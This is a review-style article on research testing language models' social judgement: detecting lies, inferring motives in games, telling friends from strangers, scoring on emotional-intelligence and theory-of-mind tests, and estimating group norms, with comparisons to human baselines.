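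The verifiability approach, which holds that honest people offer details someone could check while liars avoid them, made the models most suspicious. Truth-default theory, which holds that people are normally honest, made them most trusting. Levine, who developed truth-default theory, had no part in building the theory-guided models or analysing their results. Both theories were among the more accurate. According to Markowitz and Levine, a theory gave the models a rule for judging a statement when they lacked information, but no more information about the statement itself.

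Results also varied with the material. On the cheating interviews, accuracy ranged from about 30% to 73% depending on the theory. Response bias may explain part of this range too. Markowitz and Levine aimed for equal numbers of lies and truths, but they used every available case when a collection had fewer than 200, so the mix in these interviews may have been uneven. A theory that led a model to judge most statements true would then score well if most of the students were honest.

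Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most accurate of the four models and also the most trusting. In *Lie detection and language models*, the blogger Philosophy bear (2026) reports that a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, did better in an August 2026 test. The test used pairs of transcripts from the Miami collection. Each pair contained a truth and a lie by the same speaker, either both flattering or both unflattering. The model picked out the lie in 110 of 159 pairs (69.2%).

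People who watched the Miami videos were right 51.8% of the time, but they judged one statement at a time, which is harder than choosing between two. Using the bell curves to adjust for this, a score of 69.2% on pairs corresponds to a sensitivity of √2 × *z*(0.692), or about 0.71. An unbiased judge with that sensitivity would be right on about 64% of single statements.

That is still clearly better than people did, although comparing two statements by the same speaker also removes differences between speakers that the human judges had to deal with. In Miah and colleagues' 2025 study, GPT-4o scored 55.70% on single transcripts from the same collection, even when given labelled examples. The newer model therefore looks better, and models released since August may do better still.

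### Classifiers trained on lies

All the models so far answered from general knowledge, with at most a few instructions or examples. Researchers can instead train a classifier, a program that learns to sort new statements into lies and truths from many labelled examples. Sometimes they fine-tune an existing language model, which means training it further on the labelled statements.

Trained classifiers often detect lies much better than people do. Loconte and colleagues' 2025 paper describes a comparison on interview transcripts in which untrained people were right 54.7% of the time and expert judges 59.4%. Classifiers reached 69.4% with features taken from psychological theories and 77.3% with features extracted automatically from the text.

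The 2026 review combined results for 3,653 models on 97 datasets and estimated an average accuracy of 74.4% when half the statements are lies. Fine-tuning appears to matter more than size. Large language models, which researchers mostly used without fine-tuning, scored 1.2 percentage points below simpler statistical models. Older and smaller language models such as BERT scored 3.5 points above those statistical models. The literature search ended in March 2025, so the review doesn't cover the prompted models of 2026.

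Loconte and colleagues suggest that accuracy has a ceiling of 70–75%, since methods in which people analyse statements by hand reach about the same level. However, an average of past systems cannot establish how well the best possible system would do, and this average also mixes easy material with hard.

Miah and colleagues show that how well models detect lies depends heavily on the material. They tested prompted and fine-tuned models on three collections, and the results below use only text. The GPT-4o prompt also included a few labelled examples.

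| Model | Court testimony | Opinions of acquaintances | Hotel reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted | 79.55% | 55.70% | 74.50% |
| Llama 3.1, fine-tuned | 69.63% | 57.74% | 92.25% |
| Gemma 2, fine-tuned | 75.21% | 66.56% | 90.25% |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 76.31% | 67.92% | 88.10% |

The lowest scores are on the opinions of acquaintances (the Miami collection), where the researchers told the speakers when to lie. The other two collections have problems that could let a model score high without being able to detect lies.

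The court collection contains 121 video clips, labelled by trial outcome. A statement is labelled deceptive after a guilty verdict, and truthful after a not-guilty verdict or a later exoneration. These labels can be wrong, because courts sometimes convict innocent people and because a guilty person may still say true things in a particular clip. GPT-4o's best result is on this collection, where a model could also score well by recognising the kind of testimony that courts doubt.

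In the hotel collection, the genuine reviews came from travel websites such as TripAdvisor, and the fake ones came from paid online workers. Loconte and colleagues warn that this difference may inflate scores, since a classifier can learn to tell the two groups of writers apart. About a quarter of the reports they examined used this collection. Barkett and colleagues also used it to score o3 and Claude 3.5 Haiku, so their scores may overstate how well those models would detect other lies.

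Even with perfect labels, a classifier learns whatever separates lies from truths in its training material. People who invent a hotel stay might mention their family more often than real guests do, but that would not help in judging a student who denies cheating. In Loconte and colleagues' review, accuracy was 4.7 points lower on average when researchers tested a classifier on a different dataset. In research the review cites, classifiers trained on deceptive opinions lost far more accuracy, falling to chance on false statements about intentions. Researchers had tested only 23.96% of the models in the review on independent data.

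The blogger Philosophy bear tested whether lies could be detected from the numbers that Ministral-3-8B, a small language model, computes internally as it processes a text. A simple statistical method learned which patterns in those numbers went with lies, using separate versions for flattering and unflattering statements. It classified 238 of 318 statements correctly (74.8%) and picked the lie in 139 of 159 pairs (87.4%), compared with 110 pairs for GPT-5.6 Sol. When the method also used the same speaker's other two statements, labelled as true or false, it got 94.3% right, though the blogger calls this figure provisional.

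The pattern that marked a lie in flattering statements did not mark one in unflattering statements, as it should have if the method had found a general sign of lying. The two patterns were unrelated or even slightly opposed. The blogger concludes that the method was detecting how speakers really felt about the person they described. Speakers may sound a little cold when they praise someone they dislike, or a little warm when they criticise a friend. Those tones are signs of lying in that collection, but they wouldn't help to establish whether Maria had a train to catch.

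## Can models read motives and relationships from what people do?

Maria's colleagues didn't ask why she left the meeting, so they can only guess from what she did. If they think she walks out whenever a meeting stops being useful to her, they can test that guess by predicting whether she will leave the next time that happens.

Researchers can test models in much the same way on unstated facts, such as a person's next move or whether two people have met before. They can check a model's judgement of how friendly or tense two people seem only against raters' impressions.

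### Predicting the next move

*Can Large Language Models Infer Human Actions and Motives?* (Shrestha, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested several language models on two games from psychology. The first is the Social Prediction Game. In the version psychologists have used with people, two players each choose to share some coins or keep them. Each ends up with 10 if both share and 5 if both keep. If only one shares, the payoffs vary from round to round. A judge watches one player for 16 rounds, each against a different opponent, and predicts in each round whether that player will share.

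Here are two possible rounds:

| | Sharing earns | Keeping earns | Greedy player | Cautious player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round A | 10 if the opponent shares, 8 if not | 13 if the opponent shares, 5 if not | Keeps | Shares |
| Round B | 10 if the opponent shares, 2 if not | 7 if the opponent shares, 5 if not | Shares | Keeps |

The greedy player goes for the largest possible payoff (13 in round A, 10 in round B), while the cautious player avoids the smallest (5 and 2). Both share in half of the 16 rounds, so a judge can't tell them apart by how often they share and has to work out what each player wants.

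Researchers program the player in the game, so they know its next move and its motive and can check a model's answers against them. But a program that never breaks its rule is probably much easier to read than a person like Maria.

People are fairly good at this. Vigil-Escalera, van Baar and colleagues (2026), in *Adolescents infer latent motives to build generalizable models of others’ behavior*, had 127 people aged 10 to 20 play the game. The participants predicted 74.5% of the greedy and cautious players' choices correctly and improved over the rounds. They got only 42.4% right for two artificial players who did the opposite of what greed or caution would suggest. That is worse than guessing, presumably because they kept expecting ordinary human motives.

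Shrestha and colleagues found that the best models came close to human accuracy on players with human motives, but the models' accuracy did not improve over the rounds.

A judge can score well here without learning anything about the player. If it always assumes the player is greedy, it will be right about the greedy player in all 16 rounds and about the cautious player in 8, because the two motives lead to the same choice in half of the rounds. Its average will be 75%, about the same as the young people's. It is unclear whether the models used a shortcut like this, but an average score can't rule it out. Improvement over the rounds is better evidence that a judge has learned about the player.

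The second game tests whether the judge can use that knowledge in a new situation. In the Inspection Game, an employee chooses whether to work or shirk, and an employer chooses whether to pay for an inspection. A greedy employee shirks, hoping there will be no inspection, while a cautious one works. An employer who recognised the player's greed in the coin game should therefore be more willing to inspect.

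In four studies with 501 participants, van Baar (2021) reports that people who had learned a player's motives went on to play more strategically against the same player in a new situation. Shrestha and colleagues report that the models they tested could not recognise the motive and apply it in a new situation, and suggest that language models may lack reasoning capabilities.

That explanation looks too broad, because some models do well in similar games. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) used a different inspection game, in which the model played an employee for 150 rounds against a program that played the employer and adapted to the employee's choices. GPT-5, tested in 2025, averaged 26.6 points a round, which was not reliably different from what 67 people earned. GPT-4.1 averaged 18.5 points, but 27.8 when the researchers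 made it predict the employer's choice before making its own.

GPT-5 also did better than people at a version of rock-paper-scissors. Some opponents only reacted to results, while others tried to anticipate its next move, and GPT-5 adjusted to each kind.

These opponents had no lasting motive that the model could discover in one game and use in another, and a player could do well by tracking how the opponent reacted. The results therefore don't contradict Shrestha and colleagues' finding about transfer, but they make it hard to attribute that finding to a general inability to reason.

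Earnings are also an imperfect measure of how well a player reads an opponent. DeepSeek and Gemini 2.0 Flash earned more when they had to make a prediction first, even though DeepSeek's predictions were no better than chance and Gemini's were worse than chance. Players that changed their choices more often tended to earn more, which may explain part of the gain.

### Telling friends from strangers

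*FriendBench* (Girard, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a viewer can tell from two people's manner if they already know each other. It uses 20-second clips of 96 pairs discussing questions such as whether they would rather fly or be invisible. Half of the pairs already knew each other, as friends, relatives, partners or colleagues, and half had just met. The recordings came with this information, so answers can be checked against it. Every pair discussed the same kind of question, so the topic offered few clues.

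Separate groups of about 90 raters read transcripts, listened to the audio or watched the videos with sound. Each rater judged about 32 pairs. Girard and colleagues then gave models nearly the same instructions in July 2026. Their count of 26 models includes the same model in different formats and settings, with Gemini 3.5 Flash counted six times.

Neither people nor models with only transcripts did reliably better than guessing. The average rater was right 49.9% of the time, Claude Opus 4.8 52.1%, and the best model, GPT-4o mini, 56.2%. Both people and models did better with audio. The average rater was right 56.3% of the time, the raters' majority vote 63.5%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro 66.7%.

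The table shows the results for video. Its last two columns show what would happen with a different mix of pairs, calculated from the shares of acquaintances and strangers recognised.

| Judge | Accuracy | Acquaintances recognised | Strangers recognised | Accuracy if 90% know each other | Accuracy if 10% know each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average rater | 60.9% | 58.7% | 63.2% | 59% | 63% |
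| Raters' majority vote | 71.9% | 70.2% | 74.5% | 71% | 74% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 66.7% | 41.7% | 91.7% | 47% | 87% |

The gap between Gemini and the majority vote is only five pairs out of 96, which could easily be chance. But Gemini erred mostly in one direction, taking 28 of the 48 acquainted pairs for strangers and only four pairs of strangers for acquaintances, whereas the raters' majority made the two mistakes about equally often.

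Knowing that Gemini and the majority vote were "equally accurate" on this test isn't enough to predict how Gemini would do in a particular setting. It would do worse than a coin toss in an office where nearly everyone knows each other, but would easily beat the majority vote at an event for newcomers.

The difference is almost entirely due to response bias, because Gemini separated the two kinds of pair about as well as the majority vote did (a sensitivity of 1.12, compared with 1.16). If we assume the same bell curves as for lie detection, an unbiased judge with Gemini's sensitivity would be right on about 71% of these pairs. So Gemini seems to have picked up more from the clips than its accuracy suggests, and a less strict cut-off for "familiar" might raise that accuracy.

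The models don't share this leaning towards calling pairs strangers. Given only the audio of the same clips, Gemini 3.5 Flash recognised 81.2% of acquaintances but 45.8% of strangers, and another model, Voxtral, called every pair familiar. If the leaning simply reflected the fact that two people picked at random usually are strangers, we would expect the models to lean the same way.

People also benefited more from seeing the pairs than the models did. Their accuracy was about 4.5 percentage points higher with video than with audio alone. Gemini 3.5 Flash improved from 63.5% to 66.7%, but Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 66.7% to 57.3%, and Meta's Muse Spark also did slightly worse. The video test included only models from Google and Meta.

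Raters and models tended to struggle with the same pairs. A few pairs misled most raters in every format, so the majority label for those pairs would have been wrong.

### Two opposite headlines

The same website published Neuroscience News' *AI Still Falls Short in Understanding Human Social Interactions* and Koivula's *AI Matches Human Social Perception*. The first article is about a Johns Hopkins University study by Garcia and colleagues that used three-second clips. The second is about *GPT-4V shows human-like social perceptual capabilities at phenomenological and neural levels*, a study by Santavirta, Wu and colleagues (2025) at the University of Turku in Finland.

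| | Johns Hopkins | Turku |
|---|---|---|
| Models | More than 350 image, video and language models, including old ones such as GPT-2 | GPT-4.1, in its April 2025 version |
| Source of the ratings | A formula fitted to each model's internal numbers | The model's own answers |
| Clips | 250 three-second clips of everyday actions | 234 film clips, lasting 10.5 seconds on average |
| Input | Images or video, or captions by people for the language models | Eight still frames and a transcript of any speech |
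| Reference answer | Average rating from at least ten people | Average rating from ten people |

(GPT-4V was an earlier OpenAI model that could take in images. The Turku researchers began with models from that family but updated their results with GPT-4.1.)

Santavirta and colleagues asked for ratings of 138 features, ranging from people's movements to their personality and the tone of the interaction. They dropped two features that raters never saw in the clips. GPT-4.1's ratings closely tracked the human averages, and the researchers concluded that it could rate individual features much as people do.

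One obvious reason the results differ is the choice of model. Garcia and colleagues mostly tested systems built to recognise objects or actions. A newer model that has also been trained on huge amounts of text has more information to use when interpreting a scene of two people glaring at each other.

Words may matter just as much. In the Johns Hopkins study, language models given captions predicted the social ratings best, even though they never saw the clips. The person who wrote "two friends laugh at a joke" had already done much of the interpreting. GPT-4.1 had no captions, but it had the dialogue, and film dialogue often shows who is angry with whom. It may also have already known some of the films, since most were mainstream Hollywood productions.

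Models seem to have more trouble reading people's bodies. *Simple 3D Pose Features Support Human and Machine Social Scene Understanding* (2025) suggests that most vision models miss information that people rely on, such as gaze direction and physical contact. Models may also struggle with movement. Garcia and colleagues got almost identical results when they gave image models seven frames of each clip instead of one. This fits the low scores in *Evaluating point-light biological motion in multimodal large language models*, where models had only moving dots to judge by.

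The two studies also used different standards for matching people. SciTechDaily quotes Leyla Isik, one of the Johns Hopkins researchers, as saying that no model could match people "across the board". Garcia and colleagues tried to predict both the ratings and brain scans of people watching the clips, so a model could predict the ratings well and still fail that standard. Santavirta and colleagues also studied brain scans, but in their comparison of ratings the model had to match one person or a group of five.

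It is easier for a model to beat a single viewer than a small group. Suppose any two viewers' ratings of how hostile people seem correlate at 0.4, and their disagreements are random. One viewer's ratings will then correlate at about 0.59 with the average of nine others, while the averages of two groups of five will correlate at about 0.77. A model whose ratings correlated at 0.65 with the human average would look better than one viewer but worse than a small group. Santavirta and colleagues also averaged GPT-4.1's ratings over five runs, which brought them closer to the human averages.

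For the social ratings, both studies have only viewers' impressions and no ground truth. In a film, there may be no fact about whether a character is hostile beyond what the script implies.

Koivula quotes Santavirta as saying that AI can probably take over the monitoring of increasingly complex situations in future. A model that rated everyone 20 points more hostile than people do could raise the alarm constantly in that role, yet still get a perfect agreement score, because the scores were correlations. PsyPost adds that the clips were short and scripted, so it is an open question how well the model would do with real interactions.

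### Does one ability go with another?

A model that can tell friends from strangers may still be bad at working out what someone wants. Psychologists call the ability to work out what other people see, believe or intend "theory of mind". Many tests of it use written stories, but *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used two visual tests on nine models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro.

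In the Director Task, the model sees three blocks on a table. A figure called the director stands on the far side, and a partition hides one of the blocks from them. If the hidden block is the largest and the director asks someone to move "the largest block", the director must mean the larger of the two blocks they can see. The positions of the blocks determine the right answer, so it doesn't depend on a rater's opinion.

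Zhang and colleagues asked nine models which blocks the director could see, and the models were right 71.3% of the time. When asked which block to move, they were right 12.0% of the time and usually picked the block hidden from the director. Seven models got this second question wrong in all 12 scenes, while Gemini 3.0 Pro got it right in all 12.

When Zhang and colleagues removed the partition for seven of the models, all seven picked the right block in at least 11 scenes. So the models' earlier mistakes didn't happen because they couldn't compare sizes or follow the instruction.

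Accuracy rose to 59.3% when the models had to say what the director could see before they chose a block. Gemini 3.5 Flash went from 0 to 12 correct and GPT-5.5 from 0 to 10, but GPT-5.4 stayed at 0. Some models could evidently work out the director's view but did not use it unless the question drew attention to it. Adults in earlier research had the same problem, doing about 44 percentage points worse at acting on someone else's view than at describing it. The gap for the models was 59 points.

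The other test used short animations of two triangles. In some, one triangle appears to coax, mock or trick the other. The models saw 16 frames of each animation and described what was happening. The researchers then scored how much intention each description attributed to the triangles. On the animations meant to suggest such intentions, the models averaged 2.31 out of 5, compared with a published average of 4.3 for typical adults.

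Descriptions were judged against what the animation was meant to suggest, since triangles have no intentions. Three other language models scored the models' descriptions, whereas people had scored the adults' descriptions, so some of the gap may come from the difference in scorers. When four of the models were shown the frames in reverse order, their average score was almost unchanged, so the models may not have followed the action very closely either.

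Gemini 3.0 Pro, which had a perfect score on the Director Task, also fell short of typical adults on the triangles. Across all nine models, the rank correlation between the two tests was −0.19, so models that did well on one did not tend to do well on the other. But nine models are far too few to show whether results on the two tests are related. A rough calculation gives a plausible range of about −0.8 to 0.5 for the correlation, which includes a fairly strong link in either direction.

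The Director Task ranking is also strange. Zhang and colleagues ranked the models by the gap between describing the director's view and acting on it, with smaller gaps ranked higher. Seven models never picked the right block, so their gap equals their score for describing the view, and among them the worst at describing it rank highest. Kimi K2.6 was right about the director's view in only 5 of the 12 scenes, which gave it a gap of 42 points, close to that of human adults. GPT-5.4 was right in 10 scenes and got a gap of 83.

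## What do high scores on written tests of social judgement show?

Psychologists often test social judgement with short written stories, and language models do very well on many of these tests. Situational judgement tests cover what someone should do in an awkward situation. Emotional intelligence tests cover what someone probably feels, or how to deal with a feeling. Written theory-of-mind tests cover what a character knows, believes or means. The table gives invented examples.

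| Kind of test | Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Situational judgement | Maria promised to write the summary of a report due on Friday. On Thursday she tells you she hasn't started. Which response is best and which is worst? (a) Ask what she can still manage and share out the rest. (b) Write it yourself and say nothing. (c) Complain to the manager. (d) Wait and see. | Best: (a). Worst: (d) |
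| Emotional intelligence | Maria's manager gives her favourite project to Tom without asking her. What does she most likely feel? (a) Sadness (b) Anger (c) Guilt (d) Fear (e) Shame | (b) |
| Theory of mind: false belief | Tom leaves his umbrella by the door. While he is out, Maria moves it into a cupboard. Where will Tom look for it first? | By the door |
| Theory of mind: faux pas | Maria spends a weekend designing a poster. On Monday, Tom tells her, "I hope nobody got paid for that poster." Did Tom know that Maria had designed it? | No |

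A faux pas is a hurtful or embarrassing remark that people make because they don't know something, such as who designed the poster.

### Where the answer keys come from

The answer about the umbrella follows from the story, because Tom could not have known that Maria had moved it. The other questions leave more room for opinion, so the test writers need some basis for their answer key, the list of answers they count as correct.

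Some tests base their answer key on expert ratings. *Large language models can outperform humans in social situational judgments* (Mittelstädt, Maier and colleagues, 2024) used a teamwork test for which 109 experts, with an average of about 16 years as team consultants, had rated how effective each option was. The highest-rated option became the best answer and the lowest-rated one the worst. Because the key pools these ratings, a high score means agreeing with the consultants' average opinion.

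Other tests base their answer keys on a theory, such as appraisal theory, which holds that emotions depend on how people interpret what happens to them. Under this theory, anger fits an unwelcome event that somebody else caused, so "anger" is the correct answer in the example, although plenty of people in Maria's position would just be sad. *Why We Need a New Framework for Emotional Intelligence in AI* (2025) describes a study in which people reviewed some of a model's "wrong" answers on a test with this kind of key and found some of them plausible.

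Authors can also count as correct whatever most people, or most members of a panel, answer. *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used expert labels for emotions, checked against the agreement of several raters. The test also includes questions about what to do. In one, a best man has seen the groom behaving promiscuously, and the bride asks him the day before the wedding whether he has noticed anything. The correct answer is to advise her to postpone the wedding if she still has serious doubts. Judges get no points for suggesting that she talk to the groom or for telling her the truth. A low score on questions like this may partly reflect a difference of opinion.

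### How models compared with people

On the teamwork test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 19.4 points in 2024, compared with 14.2 for 276 people applying to become pilots. Each person and model picked the best and worst of four options in 12 situations. Each pick that matched the answer key earned a point, and choosing the best option as the worst, or the reverse, lost one, so scores could range from −24 to 24. Microsoft Copilot (17.5) and you.com's assistant (16.8) also beat the applicants, while ChatGPT with GPT-4o (14.5) and Gemini 1.5 Pro (13.9) scored about the same as them.

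In one situation, however, 59% of the applicants picked the option the consultants rated best, while none of the five chatbots did so in any of ten attempts. The answer key can't show whether the chatbots missed something that most people notice or had a defensible view of teamwork that the consultants didn't share.

The test also measures individuals only roughly. Its reliability in people, which depends on how consistently those who do well on some questions also do well on others, was between 0.44 and 0.67, where 1 is perfect. Claude's lead is therefore better evidence of agreement with this answer key than of a general social skill.

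*Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests* (Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro, 2025) reported a larger gap. In December 2024 and January 2025, the researchers gave five tests to GPT-4, o1, Copilot 365, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3. The six models averaged 81% and people averaged 56%. The researchers took the human figure from the tests' original validation studies, published between 2008 and 2019, rather than testing people alongside the models.

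For another part of the project, Schlegel and colleagues gave the same tests, two of them shortened, to 467 people online, whose scores provide a second human baseline.

| Test | Six models | Original human samples | Online participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managing emotions (STEM) | 78% | 52% | 69% (short form) |
| Understanding emotions (STEU) | 78% | 60% | 63% (short form) |
| Recognising mixed emotions (GEMOK-Blends) | 85% | 67% | 68% |
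| Regulating one's own emotions at work (GECo) | 86% | 56% | 54% |
| Managing other people's emotions at work (GECo) | 75% | 45% | 54% |

The models are ahead on all five tests with either baseline, but their average lead falls from 25 points to about 19. On the first test, their lead falls from 26 points to 9, though the short form may have had easier questions.

### Why GPT-4 did badly on faux pas

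*Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024) compared people with GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Meta's LLaMA2-70B, three models from 2023. The experiments involved 1,907 people in total, with about 50 taking each of the main tests. GPT-4 did better than people at recognising irony, understanding hints and explaining why characters in a set of "strange stories" said what they did. Both people and the models got nearly all the false-belief stories right.

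The faux pas test was the only one on which GPT-4 did worse than people. LLaMA2, otherwise the weakest model, did better than people on it, with an almost perfect score.

GPT-4 correctly identified that the remarks would hurt. It lost points when asked what the speaker had known, because it usually answered that the story didn't make this clear. Only two of 349 answers from the GPT models were that the speaker did know.

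Strachan and colleagues considered three explanations. GPT-4 might have failed to infer what the speaker knew, found several possibilities without being able to rank them, or identified the most likely one but been too cautious to commit to it. They then asked GPT-4 whether it was *more likely* that the speaker knew or didn't know. It got every answer right, which suggests that the problem was caution.

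But the correct answer was the same in every story, so a model that always answered that the speaker didn't know would also have got full marks. The researchers therefore wrote new stories with three versions of the remark. In the poster example, Tom's original remark suggests that he doesn't know who designed it. If he instead tells Maria, "You did warn us that you can't draw," he probably does know. "There's a new poster in the hall" doesn't indicate whether he knows.

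GPT-4's answers changed with the version, as did those of 900 people. LLaMA2 didn't distinguish neutral remarks from those suggesting that the speaker knew, so its excellent score on the original test may have come from a bias towards answering that the speaker didn't know.

GPT-4 still declined to choose more often than people did, in 42 of 90 neutral cases (47%) compared with 28 of 303 human answers (9%). Declining is arguably the better answer when the story contains no evidence, but the original test gave no credit for it.

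### Have the models seen the questions before?

Many psychological tests are available online, including the full questions from three of the five emotional intelligence tests. Models' training data may therefore include them, perhaps along with discussions of the answers.

Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, looked for signs that 21 models had memorised four well-known questionnaires about personality, values, morality and "dark" traits such as narcissism. They removed the most informative word from each statement and asked the models to fill it in. GPT-5 supplied the exact word 79% of the time, compared with an average of 39% for all the models. Some words are easy to guess, so these figures don't directly measure the share of statements a model has memorised.

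GPT-5 also identified almost perfectly which trait each statement measured and how to score the answers. When Han and colleagues prompted it to produce a given score, it missed by 0.1 of a point on average, while random answers would miss by about two.

These questionnaires ask people to describe themselves and have no right answers, so the experiment doesn't show that models have memorised the keys to social judgement tests. Some evidence also suggests that memory isn't the main reason for their high scores. The key to the teamwork test is available only on request. Strachan and colleagues wrote new questions for the tests that were already public, and GPT-4 did no worse on them.

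Schlegel and colleagues had GPT-4 write new versions of the five emotional intelligence tests, including the answer keys. Online participants found the new versions about as hard as the originals (63% correct against 62%), and people who did well on one version tended to do well on the other. Separate raters found that 88% of the new situations weren't very similar to any of the originals. GPT-4 must have learned something more general than a list of answers, although it had worked through the original questions before writing its own.

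### What happens when the question changes?

A model could also have learned the usual plot of a test without remembering any particular question. To check for this, researchers change a detail so that the right answer is different. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) introduces 14 new questions based on changes that had made the much older GPT-3 fail. The table gives the share of available points, including half marks for answers that were nearly right or that a model corrected when asked to explain them.

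| Model | Standard false-belief stories | Ten altered questions | Four altered questions that require picturing the scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, with reasoning | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Claude, without reasoning | 100% | 70% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 85% | 25% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 100% | 90% | 0% |
| Grok-3-mini | 100% | 90% | 0% |

In one of the last four questions, Adu leaves a flower on a chest, and Lin moves it onto a suitcase while Adu is away. Adu should see the flower as soon as he comes back, because nothing is hiding it. Claude answered that Adu would look on the chest and called the story a "classic false belief task".

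This looks like a model following a familiar script, but people can make similar mistakes. The 757 people to whom Strachan and colleagues gave altered false-belief stories also failed on half of the alterations. There is no human baseline for de Haan and colleagues' four hardest questions, so we can't tell how unusual the models' failures are.

*Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) examined tests of sexism, racism and morality, and found that reversing the order of the answer options made models' results less reliable.

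Other changes, such as whether the judge is receiving or giving help, affect people's answers more than the models'. In *Can large language models reproduce humans’ perspective-dependent judgements of gratitude?*, Chen, Chu and colleagues (2026) gave 48 Chinese students stories about 24 situations, including one where a classmate offers to share an umbrella with a student caught in a downpour. Half the students read the stories as the person receiving help, and half as the helper. All rated how grateful the recipient would be on a five-point scale. The average was 4.16 from the recipient's side and 3.41 from the helper's, a gap of about 0.76 points.

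The researchers gave the same stories to 12 models from six companies, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The models' gaps ranged from 0.05 points for DeepSeek-Flash to 0.73 for ByteDance's Doubao-2.1-Pro, the only model that wasn't clearly below the human figure. Telling the models to answer as a Chinese university student widened the gap by 0.10 on average, but they had been 0.44 short. (Extended reasoning was off throughout, so the results may not apply to models that reason before answering.)

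The models' ratings did change with what happened in the stories. When help was urgent rather than unnecessary, people rated gratitude 1.33 points higher, and the models rated it between 1.16 and 1.83 points higher.

A small gap isn't necessarily a fault. The helpers seem to have underestimated how grateful recipients feel, and a model that imitated both sides perfectly would make the same mistake. To find out whether a model judges gratitude better than human helpers do, we would have to compare the ratings it gives as a helper with the recipients' own ratings. The size of the human gap is also uncertain, since only 24 people took each side. Chen and colleagues put the gap between about 0.4 and 1.1 points.

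### Do good answers predict good behaviour?

Situational judgement scores help to predict people's job performance and helpful behaviour. But Mittelstädt told Dolan (2024), in *AI chatbots outperform humans in evaluating social situations, study finds*, that a good score doesn't guarantee that a model will respond competently in real situations. According to *Position* (2025), which argues for tests designed specifically for AI, one reason is that researchers established what the scores mean by studying people, and the same relationships may not hold for models.

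Models' scores on written tests often don't seem to match their behaviour. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* found that models' scores for sexism, racism and morality correlated only weakly, or even negatively, with their behaviour. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports a similar mismatch between how models describe themselves and how they respond to prompts.

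Lv and colleagues compared how nine models answered questions testing emotional intelligence with how they behaved in conversation. The questions were new and asked what people were feeling, how to respond to them and how serious a crisis was. The models also replied to people who described upsetting experiences, and the researchers ranked the models by comparing pairs of replies. The table shows six of the nine models.

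| Model | Questions correct, English | Rank for replies, English | Questions correct, Chinese | Rank for replies, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57% | 7th | 64% | 3rd |
| GPT-5 | 54% | 8th | 63% | 9th |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 53% | 6th | 58% | 7th |
| Doubao 1.6 | 50% | 5th | 54% | 1st |
| Kimi K2 | 47% | 1st | 52% | 2nd |
| DeepSeek R1 | 44% | 2nd | 56% | 4th |

Across the nine models, the rank correlation between scores on the questions and on the replies was about −0.3 in both languages. With so few models, that could easily be chance, but it isn't evidence that models that answer the questions well also write good replies.

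In one of the Chinese conversations, a woman had prepared an anniversary dinner, and her husband came home late without a gift. GPT-5 briefly acknowledged her feelings and then offered a list of solutions. Doubao picked up on a detail that made it worse: he had remembered the birthday of a colleague's wife.

The rankings depend partly on what people want from a reply. In English, GPT-5 came last for sounding natural but second for helping people manage their emotions, so someone who wanted practical advice might well have preferred it.

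## Do models know a group's norms better than its members do?

How Maria's colleagues would react if she ate lunch in a meeting depends on a social norm, an unwritten rule about what people in a group find acceptable. Language models seem to estimate a group's average opinion well. It is harder to say whether they do it better than the group's own members, because the best-known comparison didn't ask the members to estimate anything.

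### One model against 555 people

Strimling and colleagues combined 37 behaviours, such as belching, flirting and taking a selfie, with 15 situations, such as a bus, a church and a job interview, to get 555 scenarios. In January 2023, 555 people in the United States each rated 50 of the scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). Each scenario received about 40 ratings, and their average was the reference answer.

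In May 2025, the researchers told GPT-4.5 to imagine people from the United States rating each scenario and to estimate their average rating. They asked five times per scenario and averaged the replies. GPT-4.5's estimates differed from the human averages by 0.68 of a point on average, less than any of the 555 participants' own ratings did. Three more models took the same test in August 2025.

The participants could give only whole numbers, while the models could give decimals. This put the participants at a small disadvantage, because 6.4 is closer than 6 to an average of 6.43. The researchers therefore also rounded the models' estimates.

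| Model | Participants beaten | Participants beaten with rounded estimates | Average miss before rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 100% | 99.6% | 0.68 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.5% | 98.7% | 0.76 |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 97.8% | 0.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 98.0% | 96.0% | 0.87 |

Some participants may have been given harder scenarios than others, but the results were nearly the same when the researchers compared each participant with the models only on that participant's scenarios.

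A few of the misses were large. GPT-4.5 rated reading in church 2.73, while people rated it 6.43. Strimling and colleagues suspect that people thought of hymns, prayers and scripture, and that the models treated reading as a solitary activity that disturbs the service. If so, the error came from misinterpreting a three-word phrase rather than from a lack of knowledge about how people behave in church.

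The models also tended to make the same mistakes. All four overestimated people's tolerance of kissing at the movies and underestimated their tolerance of mumbling there. Mumbling usually sounds rude, but in a cinema it's the considerate way to talk. Across all the scenarios, the correlation between any two models' errors ranged from 0.29 to 0.60, so a second model is a weaker check on the first than it would be if their errors were independent. The models did sometimes err in opposite directions. GPT-5 rated reading in church 1.62 points too high, while Claude Sonnet 4 rated it 4.08 points too low.

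### People and models answered different questions

The models predicted the average rating, while the participants gave their own. Suppose a participant knows that Americans rate eating on a bus at about 5, but can't stand the smell and gives it a 2. This counts as an error of 3 points in the study, even though the participant is right about the norm.

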